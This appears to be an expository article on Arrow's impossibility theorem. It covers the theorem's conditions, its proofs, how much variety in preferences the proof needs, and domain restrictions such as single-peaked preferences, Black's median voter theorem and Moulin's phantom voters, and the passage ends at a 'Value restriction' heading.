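# Arrow's impossibility theorem and the diversity of preferences it requires

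## Arrow's theorem and the conditions it assumes

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of ways to turn the preferences of several people into one collective decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow published a first version in 1950 and a fuller one in his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. The theorem is about rules that combine several rankings of the same alternatives into one overall ranking. When there are three or more alternatives, no such rule can meet all of a short list of conditions, each of which looks modest on its own. One condition is that the rule must produce an overall ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings. Arrow already knew that the theorem holds under a weaker version of this condition, and a separate body of research examines how much variety in rankings the theorem needs.

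The difficulty itself is older than Arrow. The Marquis de Condorcet described it in 1785. Suppose three voters rank three alternatives, *a*, *b* and *c*, as follows, best first:

- Voter 1: *abc*
- Voter 2: *bca*
- Voter 3: *cab*

If the group settles each pair by majority vote, *a* beats *b* by two to one, because voters 1 and 3 prefer *a* and only voter 2 prefers *b*. Voters 1 and 2 prefer *b* to *c*, so *b* beats *c* by two to one. A consistent group ranking would then place *a* above *c*, but voters 2 and 3 prefer *c* to *a*, so *c* beats *a* by two to one. Although each voter's ranking is coherent, the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. The group therefore has no best alternative, because whichever one it picks, a majority prefers another.

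Arrow's 1950 paper, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, begins with the same three rankings, with disarmament, cold war and hot war as possible alternatives. Arrow thought then-recent proposals in Congress on federal aid to education showed the pattern in real life. The options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

Majority voting does not always produce a cycle. In *The French Connection*, Barnett translates another of Condorcet's examples, in which 23 of 60 voters have the ranking *acb*, 19 have *bca*, 16 have *cba* and 2 have *cab*. Here *c* beats *a* by 37 to 23 and beats *b* by 41 to 19, while *b* beats *a* by 35 to 25. These majorities form the ranking *cba*. Whether a cycle occurs therefore depends on the combination of rankings the voters have.

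### Alternatives, orderings, profiles and rules

Condorcet and his successors mostly studied the properties of particular voting methods. Arrow instead listed properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods have them. For that he needed a framework general enough to cover every method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives this framework in its now standard form.

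The alternatives are whatever needs ranking, such as candidates, policies or distributions of income. An ordering is a ranking of all the alternatives that is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two alternatives, one is at least as good as the other. Transitive means that if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. An ordering may contain ties, so it is technically called a "weak ordering". It does not record strength of preference, so a voter who barely prefers *a* to *b* contributes the same information as one who strongly prefers *a*. Arrow left strength out deliberately, because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's.

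A profile is a list of orderings of the same alternatives, one for each person. Condorcet's three rankings make up one profile. An aggregation rule is a function that gives one overall ranking for each profile in its domain, which is the set of profiles it has to accept. (Arrow called this a "social welfare function", which is easily confused with an older idea of the same name in welfare economics.) The people and the alternatives are the same in every profile, and only the orderings differ.

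### The five conditions

Arrow's theorem puts five conditions on an aggregation rule.

1. *Unrestricted domain.* Every possible list of orderings, one for each person, is in the domain. A procedure that gave no answer when the voters had Condorcet's three rankings would fail this condition.
2. *Social ordering.* For every profile in the domain, the overall ranking is itself an ordering, hence complete and transitive. Pairwise majority voting fails because of the cycle.
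3. *Weak Pareto.* If everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the overall ranking puts *x* strictly above *y*. A rule that always places some favoured alternative *z* on top fails as soon as everyone prefers something else to *z*.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If everyone ranks *x* and *y* the same way in one profile as in another, the overall ranking of *x* and *y* is the same in both. Pairwise majority voting passes, since a count of who prefers *x* to *y* uses no other information.
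5. *Non-dictatorship.* There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference is also a strict preference of the overall ranking, in every profile of the domain. A rule that simply copies voter 1's ordering fails.

The number of conditions varies between authors. Arrow made the second condition part of the definition of a rule, and *Arrow's impossibility result*, a chapter of Wulf Gaertner's textbook on social choice, follows him and so counts four. An advantage of listing it separately is that pairwise majority voting then counts as a rule that fails only one condition. Arrow's 1950 list had two other conditions in place of weak Pareto. One was that if the group ranks *x* above *y*, moving *x* up in people's rankings must not change that. The other was that for every pair *x* and *y*, some combination of individual rankings must lead the group to put *y* above *x*. Arrow derived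 weak Pareto from these two conditions and independence, whereas later authors mostly assume it from the start.

Arrow's theorem uses "dictator" as a technical term for a person whose strict preferences match the outcome across the whole domain. Other people's preferences can still decide between two alternatives when the dictator is indifferent, and the definition does not mention power or influence. Whether such a match is objectionable when the domain is small is a separate question.

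### What independence forbids

Independence is the hardest of the five to grasp, and a rule that breaks it helps. The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an alternative points for its place in each voter's ranking. With four alternatives, a first place earns 4 points, a second 3, a third 2 and a last place 1, and the totals determine the overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to two profiles that differ only in voter 1's ranking:

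| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | *abcd* | *acdb* |
| Voter 2 | *bacd* | *bacd* |
| Voter 3 | *bacd* | *bacd* |
| Points for *a* | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 |
| Points for *b* | 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |
| Overall | *b* above *a* | *a* above *b* |

Voter 1 prefers *a* to *b* in both profiles, and voters 2 and 3 prefer *b* to *a* in both. Independence therefore requires the overall order of *a* and *b* to stay the same, but it flips because voter 1 has moved *b* below *c* and *d*.

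The example also illustrates one of the better arguments for independence. The political scientist Iain McLean defends the condition because voting methods without it are open to gross manipulation. If the first profile contains everyone's sincere preferences, voter 1 can get *a* to the top by pretending to think *b* the worst of the four. Gerry Mackie, a critic of the condition, points to the American presidential election of 2000. Independence requires that the overall ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush not depend on how voters felt about Ralph Nader, but Nader was on the ballot and so was hardly irrelevant in the ordinary sense of the word.

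Arrow's own illustration of independence caused confusion. He imagined that a candidate dies after the voters have filed their rankings, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on where the dead candidate stood. In his example, two voters rank four candidates *xyzw* and a third ranks them *zwxy*. With the same points as above, *x* wins, but if *y* is removed, *x* and *z* tie, even though every voter places *y* below *x*. This is a real oddity of the method, but it comes from changing the set of candidates within a single profile. Independence, as the theorem uses it, keeps the alternatives the same and compares two profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the example apparently fails to illustrate the condition, although scholars still disagree about whether Arrow confused two conditions.

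Independence constrains only how a rule treats the same pair, *x* and *y*, in different profiles. It does not require the rule to treat *x* and *y* the same way as another pair, *z* and *w*, even if people's preferences over the two pairs are exactly alike.

### The theorem

For a finite number of people and at least three alternatives, no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions.

With three or more alternatives, any rule that accepts every profile, satisfies unanimity and independence, and always returns an ordering has a dictator. The result does not hold for two alternatives, where majority voting meets every condition because a cycle needs at least three.

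*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) restates the theorem in a form that resembles Condorcet's discovery. It drops social ordering, keeps the other four conditions, and proves that any rule meeting those four gives an intransitive result for at least one profile. It also proves that for some profile the cycle runs through all the alternatives, so that no part of a ranking from best to worst survives. On this reading, every rule of the permitted kind fails for some profile in the way that majority voting fails for the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. The proof guarantees only that such a profile exists somewhere in an unrestricted domain, so the guarantee no longer holds if the domain excludes that profile.

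According to Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, Arrow's 1951 statement of the theorem contained a minor error, which J. H. Blau discovered in 1957. The version now in use comes from the 1963 edition of Arrow's book. Blau had also offered a correct version, but Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, objected that its assumptions were far stronger than Arrow's and that the theorem therefore seemed to lose much of its practical significance. This kind of objection is generally fair, because the more an impossibility theorem assumes, the easier it is to avoid its conclusion.

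### How much unrestricted domain demands

There are 13 weak orderings of three alternatives. Six have no ties, six have one tied pair, and one ties all three. The second six arise because there are three possible pairs, and the remaining alternative can rank above or below the tied pair. If each of three people may have any of the 13 orderings, there are 13 × 13 × 13, or 2,197, possible profiles. An aggregation rule that satisfies unrestricted domain must produce an overall ranking for every one of them. With four alternatives, there are 75 weak orderings and, for three people, 421,875 profiles.

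The alternatives are the same in all 2,197 profiles, and only people's preferences among them vary. The condition therefore does not require a rule to handle different slates of candidates from year to year. A domain can be unrestricted with just two alternatives, which allow three orderings and, for three people, 27 profiles. Real voting methods have to work for many elections with different candidates, which Arrow's framework does not model directly. The theorem is still relevant to them, because if no acceptable method exists for one slate and one electorate, presumably none exists for a whole series of elections.

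Arrow required a rule to accept every profile because people choose the rule before they know the preferences it will be applied to. If we want to assume nothing in advance about people's tastes, he wrote, the rule must be defined "for every logically possible set of individual orderings". The less we know about the voters, the more profiles the rule must cover, up to all 2,197 if we know nothing. The economist Serge Kolm gave a different reason, which applies even when the actual preferences are known. He argued that a procedure is justified partly by how it would have treated people had their preferences been different.

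If something is known about people's preferences beforehand, a rule only has to accept the profiles that fit. Arrow said in his 1950 paper that he would not, in general, require a rule to accept every logically possible profile, only the admissible ones, meaning those consistent with what one may assume about how people form their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people dividing a pie who care only about the size of their own slice, so the rule for dividing it doesn't have to provide for someone who would rather have less.

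If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about getting a bigger slice, the possible divisions fix each person's ordering. The domain then contains only one profile, meaning one set of individual orderings. Ranking the divisions by the size of the smallest slice meets the other four conditions. It produces an ordering, and if everyone's slice is bigger in one division than in another, the smallest slice is bigger too. No one person's preferences always determine the ranking. Independence holds trivially because it compares rankings across profiles, and here there is only one.

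Add a second good and the same assumption about selfishness achieves much less. In an example from Arrow, two people share ten units of each of two commodities, and there are three ways to share them:

| Distribution | Person 1 receives | Person 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 5 and 1 | 5 and 9 |
| *y* | 4 and 2 | 6 and 8 |
| *z* | 3 and 3 | 7 and 7 |

Both people care only about their own goods and prefer more to less. But to get more of one commodity, each has to accept less of the other, so these assumptions don't determine how either person ranks the three distributions. Each person could have any of the 13 possible orderings, which makes 169 profiles for the pair. Arrow proved his 1950 theorem for exactly this situation.

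A restriction on preferences can remove the impossibility or leave it in place, and the number of profiles it excludes is a poor guide to which. If nobody is ever indifferent between two alternatives, each of three people has six possible orderings of three alternatives instead of 13, and the domain falls from 2,197 profiles to 216. Le Breton and Weymark report that the theorem still holds on this smaller domain, with only small changes to the proof. Arrow wrote in 1950 that a rule must work for "some sufficiently wide range" of preferences, and how wide is sufficient depends on which profiles the proof uses.

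## Which profiles the proof uses

The standard proof of Arrow's theorem shows that any rule meeting all the conditions other than non-dictatorship has a dictator. Each step relies on a particular kind of profile, so listing those profiles shows how much of the unrestricted domain the theorem needs. *Arrow’s impossibility result* sets out the proof in full, in a form close to Arrow's 1963 version and to the one in a 1970 book by the economist Amartya Sen.

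The proof works with decisive groups. A group is decisive for *x* over *y* if *x* ranks above *y* in the overall ranking whenever everyone in the group strictly prefers *x* to *y*, whatever other people prefer. Weak Pareto makes the group of all people decisive for every pair. The proof shows that some smaller group is decisive too, then a smaller one still, until a single person is left.

The proof also needs a weaker notion, that of an almost decisive group. A group is almost decisive for *x* over *y* if society ranks *x* above *y* when everyone in the group prefers *x* to *y* and everyone else has the opposite strict preference. A group that wins against total opposition would presumably also win against partial opposition, but the proof has to establish this because none of Arrow's five conditions directly requires that extra support for *x* not hurt *x*.

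### From one pair to every pair

Suppose a group *G* is almost decisive for *x* over *y*, and let *z* be any third alternative. The proof uses a profile in which everyone in *G* ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, and everyone else ranks *y* above both *x* and *z*.

1. Everyone in *G* prefers *x* to *y* and everyone else prefers *y* to *x*, so *x* is above *y* overall, because *G* is almost decisive for that pair.
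2. Everyone, inside *G* and outside it, prefers *y* to *z*. By weak Pareto, *y* is above *z* overall.
3. The overall ranking is transitive, so *x* is above *z*.

The profile's description does not specify how the people outside *G* rank *x* against *z*. Each of them may have *yxz*, or *yzx*, or *y* on top with the other two tied, and the three steps work for every combination. These combinations include every way the outsiders can rank *x* and *z*. So in any profile in the domain where *G* prefers *x* to *z*, everyone's preferences over that pair match those in one of the combinations, and by independence society must rank *x* above *z* there too. *G* is therefore fully decisive for *x* over *z*, although it was assumed to be only almost decisive for *x* over *y*.

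The same reasoning, with the alternatives in other positions, gives *G* every ordered pair among the three:

| *G* ranks | Everyone else ranks | *G* already wins | Weak Pareto gives | So *G* decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *xyz* | *y* above *x* and *z* | *x* over *y* | *y* over *z* | *x* over *z* |
| *zxy* | *x* below *y* and *z* | *x* over *y* | *z* over *x* | *z* over *y* |
| *yxz* | *x* below *y* and *z* | *x* over *z* | *y* over *x* | *y* over *z* |
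| *yzx* | *z* above *x* and *y* | *y* over *z* | *z* over *x* | *y* over *x* |
| *zyx* | *y* below *x* and *z* | *y* over *x* | *z* over *y* | *z* over *x* |
| *xzy* | *z* above *x* and *y* | *x* over *z* | *z* over *y* | *x* over *y* |

The profiles in which *G* ranks *xzy* bring the argument back to the pair it started from, and *G* is now decisive over that pair without qualification. If there are three people and *G* is one of them, each of the other two has three permitted rankings, so each row of the table stands for nine profiles. The whole table uses 54 of the 2,197 possible profiles.

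The same table also works for further alternatives. To show that *G* is decisive over a pair *u* and *v*, we apply the table first to *x*, *y* and *u*, which makes *G* decisive for *x* over *u*, and then to *x*, *u* and *v*, which makes it decisive for *u* over *v* and for *v* over *u*. Sen called this spread of decisiveness "field-expansion".

### From everyone to one person

Now take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts. Consider this profile:

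- One part of the group: *xyz*
- The other part: *zxy*
- Everyone outside the group: *yzx*

These are Condorcet's three rankings again. Both parts of the group prefer *x* to *y*, so the rule puts *x* above *y*. The next step of the proof depends on where the rule puts *z*.

If *z* is above *y*, the people with *zxy* have prevailed against everyone else, because nobody else prefers *z* to *y*. If not, *y* is at least level with *z*, and since *x* is above *y*, *x* must be above *z*. The people with *xyz* have then prevailed against everyone else, because nobody else prefers *x* to *z*. By independence, whichever part prevailed would also prevail in any other profile with the same preferences over that pair. That part is therefore almost decisive for the pair, and by the table it is decisive for every pair.

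The proof starts with the group of everyone and keeps splitting it. Because the number of people is finite, the process ends with one person who is decisive for every pair and is therefore a dictator.

At the first split nobody is outside the group, so only the rankings *xyz* and *zxy* occur. With two people and three alternatives, this one profile makes one of the two almost decisive for some pair. The table, with its letters changed as needed, then uses 18 profiles to show that this person is a dictator. Since it could be either person, the proof uses at most 1 + 18 + 18 = 37 of the 169 possible profiles. There must be a dictator on any domain that contains those 37.

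Other proofs use similar profiles but reach them differently. A second proof in *Arrow's impossibility result*, due to Philip Reny and based largely on work by John Geanakoplos, begins with everyone ranking *a* first and *b* last. It then moves *b* to the top of each person's ranking, one person at a time. By weak Pareto, the social ranking has *a* above *b* at the start and *b* above *a* at the end, so *b* must first overtake *a* at some person's turn. This person turns out to be the dictator. In the profile that completes the argument, the pivotal person ranks *acb* and everyone else may put *c* above both *a* and *b*, with *a* and *b* in either order. Earlier steps put *a* above *c* in the social ranking, and unanimity puts *c* above *b*, so *a* is above *b*. With *x*, *y* and *z* for *a*, *b* and *c*, this is the profile in which *G* ranks *xzy*.

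### What variety contributes

Independence does not itself require a rule to treat two different pairs alike, yet the table shows that a group that can prevail on one pair can prevail on all of them.

If, in a single profile, a group prefers *x* to *y* and prevails, and everyone prefers *y* to *z*, then transitivity requires society to rank *x* above *z*, as the group does. Independence extends that result to every other profile with the same individual preferences over *x* and *z*. So the domain must contain profiles in which the group prefers *x* to *y* and everyone prefers *y* to *z*, including one for each combination of preferences that people outside the group might have over *x* and *z*.

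Suppose instead that everyone ranks *x* and *y* above *z* in every profile. A group may still determine how the rule ranks *x* against *y*, but no profile places *z* anywhere else, so this has no consequences for *z*. If the domain contains only one profile, a group's power over one pair does not extend to any other. An impossibility theorem for that setting requires a separate assumption of neutrality, which means that the rule treats all pairs alike. With an unrestricted domain, the part of neutrality that the proof needs follows from the other conditions.

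Le Breton and Weymark point out that the proof requires profiles with particular preferences over pairs and triples, and that these profiles may not exist in economic problems. One example is dividing a pie among people who each care only about their own share.

### Free triples and chains of them

Every row of the table concerns three alternatives. By independence, where people rank the other alternatives does not affect the overall ranking of those three. This suggests a domain condition much weaker than Arrow's.

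Three alternatives form a free triple if every combination of individual rankings of them occurs somewhere in the domain. With three people, there are 2,197 such combinations. It doesn't matter how people rank the other alternatives. Arrow's theorem applies to a free triple as though no other alternatives existed, so a rule that meets the other conditions has a local dictator, a person whose strict preferences among those three always prevail.

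A domain has the free triple property if every set of three alternatives is a free triple. *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory* (2014) states the theorem with this condition in place of Arrow's, while keeping the name "unrestricted domain". In symbols, for a set of alternatives *A* and a domain *D*:

> for all *a*, *b*, *c* in *A* and every profile *p* of orderings of {*a*, *b*, *c*}, there is a profile *q* in *D* that agrees with *p* on {*a*, *b*, *c*}.

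To see that this suffices, take two free triples with two alternatives in common, say {*x*, *y*, *z*} and {*y*, *z*, *w*}. Each has a local dictator. If the two dictators were different people, the domain would contain a profile in which one prefers *y* to *z* and the other prefers *z* to *y*. The overall ranking would then have to put *y* and *z* each strictly above the other, which is impossible. So the two triples have the same local dictator. When every triple is free, steps of this kind lead from any triple to any other, so the same person is the local dictator on every triple.

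The free triple property can hold on a small domain. Suppose there are four alternatives and nobody is ever indifferent, which leaves 24 possible orderings. Allow each person only these six:

*abcd*, *badc*, *cadb*, *cbda*, *dacb*, *dbca*

These six orderings rank any three of the four alternatives in all six possible ways. For *a*, *b* and *c* they give *abc*, *bac*, *cab*, *cba*, *acb* and *bca*, and the same check works for the other triples. With three people, the domain has 216 of the 13,824 possible profiles, under 2 percent. The version of Arrow's theorem for strict preferences still applies to each triple, and any two triples share two alternatives, so there is still a dictator even on this small domain.

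Not every triple has to be free. A domain has the chain property if every pair of alternatives belongs to some free triple and any two free triples are joined by a sequence of free triples, each sharing two alternatives with the next. The argument about shared dictators then applies to each consecutive pair of triples in the sequence. Suppose there are four alternatives and every weak ordering is allowed except those that rank *b* above *c* and *c* above *d*. This excludes seven of the 75 orderings, because *a* can be in any of seven places relative to the other three. The triple {*b*, *c*, *d*} is no longer free, but {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*} and {*a*, *c*, *d*} still are. For instance, any ranking of *a*, *b* and *c* is allowed when *d* is on top. These three free triples together contain every pair, and each shares two alternatives with the next, so one person dictates over every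 pair, including those in {*b*, *c*, *d*}.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers versions of the theorem with these weaker conditions logically better because they are more informative, though it says unrestricted domain is simpler to state and may be more intuitive. It adds that the weaker conditions still require a lot of variety. There are only six orderings above, but the three people must be able to hold them in every combination.

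Both conditions are sufficient for the impossibility, but neither is necessary, since Le Breton and Weymark describe a domain on which there is always a dictator even though it has a pair that belongs to no free triple. Kalai and Muller (1977), in *Characterization of Domains Admitting Nondictatorial Social Welfare Functions and Nonmanipulable Voting Procedures*, set out to characterise the domains on which a rule without a dictator does exist.

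### Why one free triple is not enough

A single free triple is enough to defeat majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the domain then always includes a profile like Condorcet's, on which majority voting produces a cycle. Some other rules are not defeated by a single free triple.

Suppose there are five alternatives in two blocks, {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*d*, *e*}. People can rank the alternatives within each block in any way, independently of one another, but everyone puts *a*, *b* and *c* above *d* and *e*. Each person then has 13 × 3 = 39 possible orderings, out of the 541 weak orderings of five alternatives. One possible rule ranks *a*, *b* and *c* as person 1 does and *d* and *e* as person 2 does, and puts the first block above the second.

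This rule always produces an ordering and meets every condition except unrestricted domain. It satisfies weak Pareto because the person who decides a block shares any unanimous preference within it, and everyone agrees about pairs that cross the blocks. It satisfies independence because the overall ranking of any pair depends on at most one person's preference over that pair. Nobody is a dictator, because person 1 can be overruled on *d* and *e*, and person 2 on *a*, *b* and *c*.

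Decisiveness stops spreading at the boundary between the blocks. Person 1 is decisive for *a* over *b*, and the steps in the table would make person 1 decisive for *a* over *d* and then for *e* over *d*. The second step needs a profile in which person 1 ranks *e* above *a* and *a* above *d*, but no such profile exists because nobody ever ranks *e* above *a*.

This rule is not much of a way out of Arrow's theorem. Person 1 still decides the ranking of *a*, *b* and *c*, as some one person must, because those three form a free triple. Everyone agrees on the six pairs that cross the blocks, so person 1 gets the preferred result there too. Of the ten pairs, person 1 can lose only on *d* and *e*, and that possibility is all that keeps person 1 from being a dictator under Arrow's definition. Using majority voting to rank *d* and *e* would improve the rule a little, but nothing similar is possible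 in the larger block.

With two separate free triples in place of the blocks, there can be two local dictators, one for each triple. An overlap of one alternative does not prevent split control either. Le Breton and Weymark give a case with two people and four alternatives, three of which form a free triple. Person 1 always ranks the fourth alternative best, and person 2 always ranks it worst. Suppose the overall ranking follows person 1 on the free triple and puts the fourth alternative last. Person 2 then prevails on each pair that contains the fourth alternative, and each such pair shares one alternative with the triple that person 1 controls. Their areas of control have no pair in common, so no contradiction arises and neither is a dictator.

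Arrow's first statement of the theorem overlooked this gap, and Blau corrected the error. In the usual account, the domain condition in Arrow's 1951 book was too weak because it required free rankings of only some three alternatives. Blau replaced it with a stronger condition, though Le Breton and Weymark add that Arrow then found one of the axioms in Blau's version redundant. Murakami accepted Blau's criticism but argued that it was less serious than it appeared and left the essence of Arrow's argument virtually unchanged. The example with two blocks supports that view. The theorem still holds in full on the free triple, but it does not follow that a dictator over that triple is a dictator over all the alternatives.

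Many domains lie between those with a single free triple and those with the free triple property, and on these one person may dictate over more or fewer pairs. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Social choice trade-off results for conditions on triples of alternatives*, quantify the relation between the scope of dictatorial power and the extent to which a domain has the free triple property.

### A proof from dictatorial profiles

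In the proof by decisive groups, we look for a person who prevails throughout the domain. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, looks at one profile at a time. He calls a profile dictatorial for a rule if the overall ranking matches some person's ranking and nobody with a different ranking can change the overall ranking by changing only their own. He assumes that all individual and overall rankings are strict.

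His first result is that a rule has a dictator if and only if all its profiles are dictatorial. It does not use weak Pareto or independence. The harder direction starts from a profile in which as few people as possible share the overall ranking. Suppose at least two people share it. Give everyone else one common ranking that differs from it. By assumption, this does not change the outcome. Then give one of the people who share the overall ranking a third ranking. The new outcome must be somebody's ranking. It cannot be the common ranking of the others, because then switching the third ranking back would leave the outcome unchanged, but we know that switching back restores the original overall ranking. So the outcome is either the original ranking, which has now lost a supporter, or the third ranking, which has only one. Either way, fewer people share the overall ranking than before, which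 contradicts the choice of profile. Hence only one person shared it in the original profile, and Bonifacio then shows that this person is the dictator.

This also explains why the theorem doesn't hold for two alternatives. The argument needs three different rankings, and two alternatives have only two strict ones. It needs a finite number of people as well. With infinitely many, every profile can be dictatorial without any individual being a dictator. Bonifacio traces this possibility to work by Kirman and Sondermann in 1972.

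The second result is that independence turns any profile that is not dictatorial into one that violates weak Pareto. A small case with two people illustrates the method. Suppose person 1 has *bac*, person 2 has *acb*, and the rule returns *abc*. Nobody has the ranking *abc*, so the profile is not dictatorial. It doesn't violate weak Pareto either, because the only thing the two people agree on is that *a* is better than *c*, and the rule respects that. Now change the profile as follows:

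| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | *bac* | *bca* |
| Person 2 | *acb* | *cab* |

Neither person has changed their mind about *a* and *b*, or about *b* and *c*. By independence, *a* is still above *b* overall and *b* is still above *c*, so *a* must be above *c*. But both people now prefer *c* to *a*. A rule that satisfies weak Pareto and independence therefore cannot return *abc* for the original profile if its domain also contains the changed one.

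The general method is to take the overall ranking, cut it between any two neighbours that a person ranks in the opposite order, and swap the pieces. For person 1, the cut falls between *a* and *b*, so *a* and *bc* become *bca*. For person 2, it falls between *b* and *c*, so *ab* and *c* become *cab*. If some people share the overall ranking, an earlier step replaces their rankings with slightly different ones that don't change the outcome.

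Bonifacio assumes that the domain contains every profile of strict rankings, so his theorem does not reduce the variety that earlier work had shown to be sufficient. It is more useful for working out why a particular restriction helps. In the example, the outcome *abc* is possible only on a domain that excludes the profile *bca*, *cab*, the rankings of voters 2 and 3 in Condorcet's example.

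## Restrictions that let majority rule work

A domain restriction helps when it keeps out the profiles that would force a reasonable rule to break one of the other conditions. The economist Duncan Black found the best-known restriction of this kind in 1948, two years before Arrow's first paper, while he was studying majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with three bears who must decide how hot to make their shared pot of porridge. Their rankings, best first, are:

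- Papa: hot, warm, cold
- Mama: cold, warm, hot
- Baby: warm, hot, cold

Baby prefers hot porridge to cold because hot porridge cools. Mama and Baby outvote Papa on warm against hot, while Papa and Baby outvote Mama on warm against cold and on hot against cold. The majority ranking is therefore warm, hot, cold. The bears have three different favourites, as Condorcet's voters did, but their majorities do not form a cycle because no bear ranks warm last. In Condorcet's example, each of the three alternatives is some voter's last choice.

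The bears' preferences are single-peaked, which means that the alternatives can be arranged in one line, here from cold to hot, on which each person has one best point and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it on either side. Alternatives on opposite sides of the best point can be ranked either way, so Baby could equally have put cold second. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, prove that preferences are single-peaked on a line exactly when they have no valleys, meaning that nobody ranks the middle one of any three alternatives below both of the others. A politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20 percent, with 70 percent second and 40 percent third, would fail this test.

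### Black's theorem

Black's theorem has two parts, both for an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. The first is that the median voter's best point beats every rival. When the voters are ordered from left to right by their best points, the median voter has equal numbers on each side. If *c* is the median voter's best point, then that voter and everyone further right have their best points at *c* or to its right, so they all prefer *c* to any rival on its left. Together they are more than half of the voters, so *c* wins. The same argument, reversed, covers rivals to the right.

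The second part is that the whole majority relation is transitive. Suppose that nobody is indifferent between any two alternatives. With an odd number of voters no pair can tie, so if transitivity fails, some three alternatives form a cycle. Call the middle one on the line *b*, the one that beats it *a*, and the remaining one *c*. The cycle is then *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. More than half of the voters prefer *c* to *a*, and more than half prefer *a* to *b*, so at least one voter does both. That voter has the ranking *cab*, which puts the middle alternative last. This is a valley, which single-peaked preferences rule out. Le Breton and Weymark state a version of the theorem that also allows voters to be indifferent between alternatives on opposite sides of their best point.

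The majority ranking can differ from every voter's ranking. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, three voters rank four alternatives *abcd*, *bcda* and *cbad*, all single-peaked on the line *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, and the majority ranking is *bcad*. On an unrestricted domain, Bonifacio's method would turn this outcome into a violation of weak Pareto by changing the profile to *adbc*, *dbca*, *cadb*. Each voter still ranks *b* and *c*, *c* and *a*, and *a* and *d* as before, so independence would keep *b* above *c*, *c* above *a*, and *a* above *d*. This would put *b* above *d*, although all three voters now prefer *d* to *b*. But *adbc* is not single-peaked on that line, so the single-peaked domain excludes the changed profile and the contradiction does not arise.

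Majority rule on this domain meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. Black's theorem shows that it always produces a social ordering. Weak Pareto holds because a unanimous preference is also a majority preference. Majority rule satisfies independence on any domain. There is no dictator, because for each bear the domain contains a profile in which that bear prefers hot to cold and the other two prefer cold to hot. Unrestricted domain fails because the domain excludes profiles in which a bear ranks warm last.

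The proof by decisive groups cannot be completed on this domain because decisiveness can spread in only one direction along the line. Suppose *y* lies between *x* and *z*. Le Breton and Weymark report a result by Ehlers and Storcken that a group decisive for *x* over *y* is also decisive for *x* over *z*, and then for *y* over *z*. In Arrow's setting, the group would then become decisive for *y* over *x*. But that step needs a profile in which people outside the group rank *zxy*, which this domain excludes because nobody may rank *y* last.

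### How many orderings remain

Of the *m* factorial strict orderings of *m* alternatives, 2 to the power *m* − 1 are single-peaked on a fixed line. Last place in such an ordering must go to an alternative at one of the two ends of the line, next-to-last place to one at either end of what remains, and so on until one alternative is left. Filling in a ranking from the bottom therefore takes *m* − 1 choices between two ends.

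| Alternatives | Strict orderings | Single-peaked on a fixed line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 13% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 0.014% |

The restriction is less severe if the line may differ from one profile to the next. With three voters, three alternatives and no ties, a fixed line allows 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of the 216 profiles. A line that may vary allows 168, excluding only the 48 in which each alternative is some voter's last choice. Majority rule produces a cycle in only 12 of the 216, so even the looser restriction excludes 36 profiles without a cycle.

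### Even numbers and phantom voters

Black's theorem needs an odd number of voters. If Papa goes out, Mama and Baby disagree about cold against warm and about cold against hot, so both pairs tie under majority rule. A transitive ranking would then have to treat hot and warm as equally good, but both bears prefer warm. Majority rule therefore fails to produce a transitive ranking, but only because of the ties. Elkind and colleagues show that the strict majority preferences remain transitive and that there is always an alternative that no majority would replace.

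The economist Hervé Moulin repaired this in 1980 by adding a phantom voter, a fixed single-peaked ordering that the rule counts as one more vote in every profile. If the phantom has Papa's old ranking, the majority ranking for Mama and Baby is again warm, hot, cold. The number of votes is now odd, so Black's theorem applies. The rule still satisfies independence because the phantom's ranking never changes, and it still satisfies weak Pareto as long as real voters outnumber phantoms.

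With an odd number of real voters, phantoms aren't needed to get an ordering, but adding them produces more rules that meet Arrow's conditions. Le Breton and Weymark use *n* − 1 phantoms for *n* voters and note that the resulting rules also treat all voters alike, which is a stronger requirement than having no dictator. Suppose the three bears add two phantoms who both rank cold, warm, hot. A colder porridge now gets at least three of the five votes against a hotter one if even one bear prefers it, and the hotter porridge wins only if all three bears prefer it. Each bear alone is therefore decisive for colder over hotter, but none is a dictator. The rule heavily favors colder porridge, which Arrow's conditions allow because none of them requires a rule to treat the alternatives alike.

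Moulin wanted to find voting rules that reward honesty. Under the median rule, a bear whose best point is colder than the outcome cannot gain by exaggerating. Reporting an even colder best point leaves the median where it is, and reporting a hotter one either leaves it there or moves it further away. Moulin considered rules on a fixed line that choose one winner, treat voters alike, respect unanimous preferences and give nobody a reason to lie. He proved that these are exactly the rules that take the median of the *n* reported best points and *n* − 1 fixed ones.

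### Value restriction

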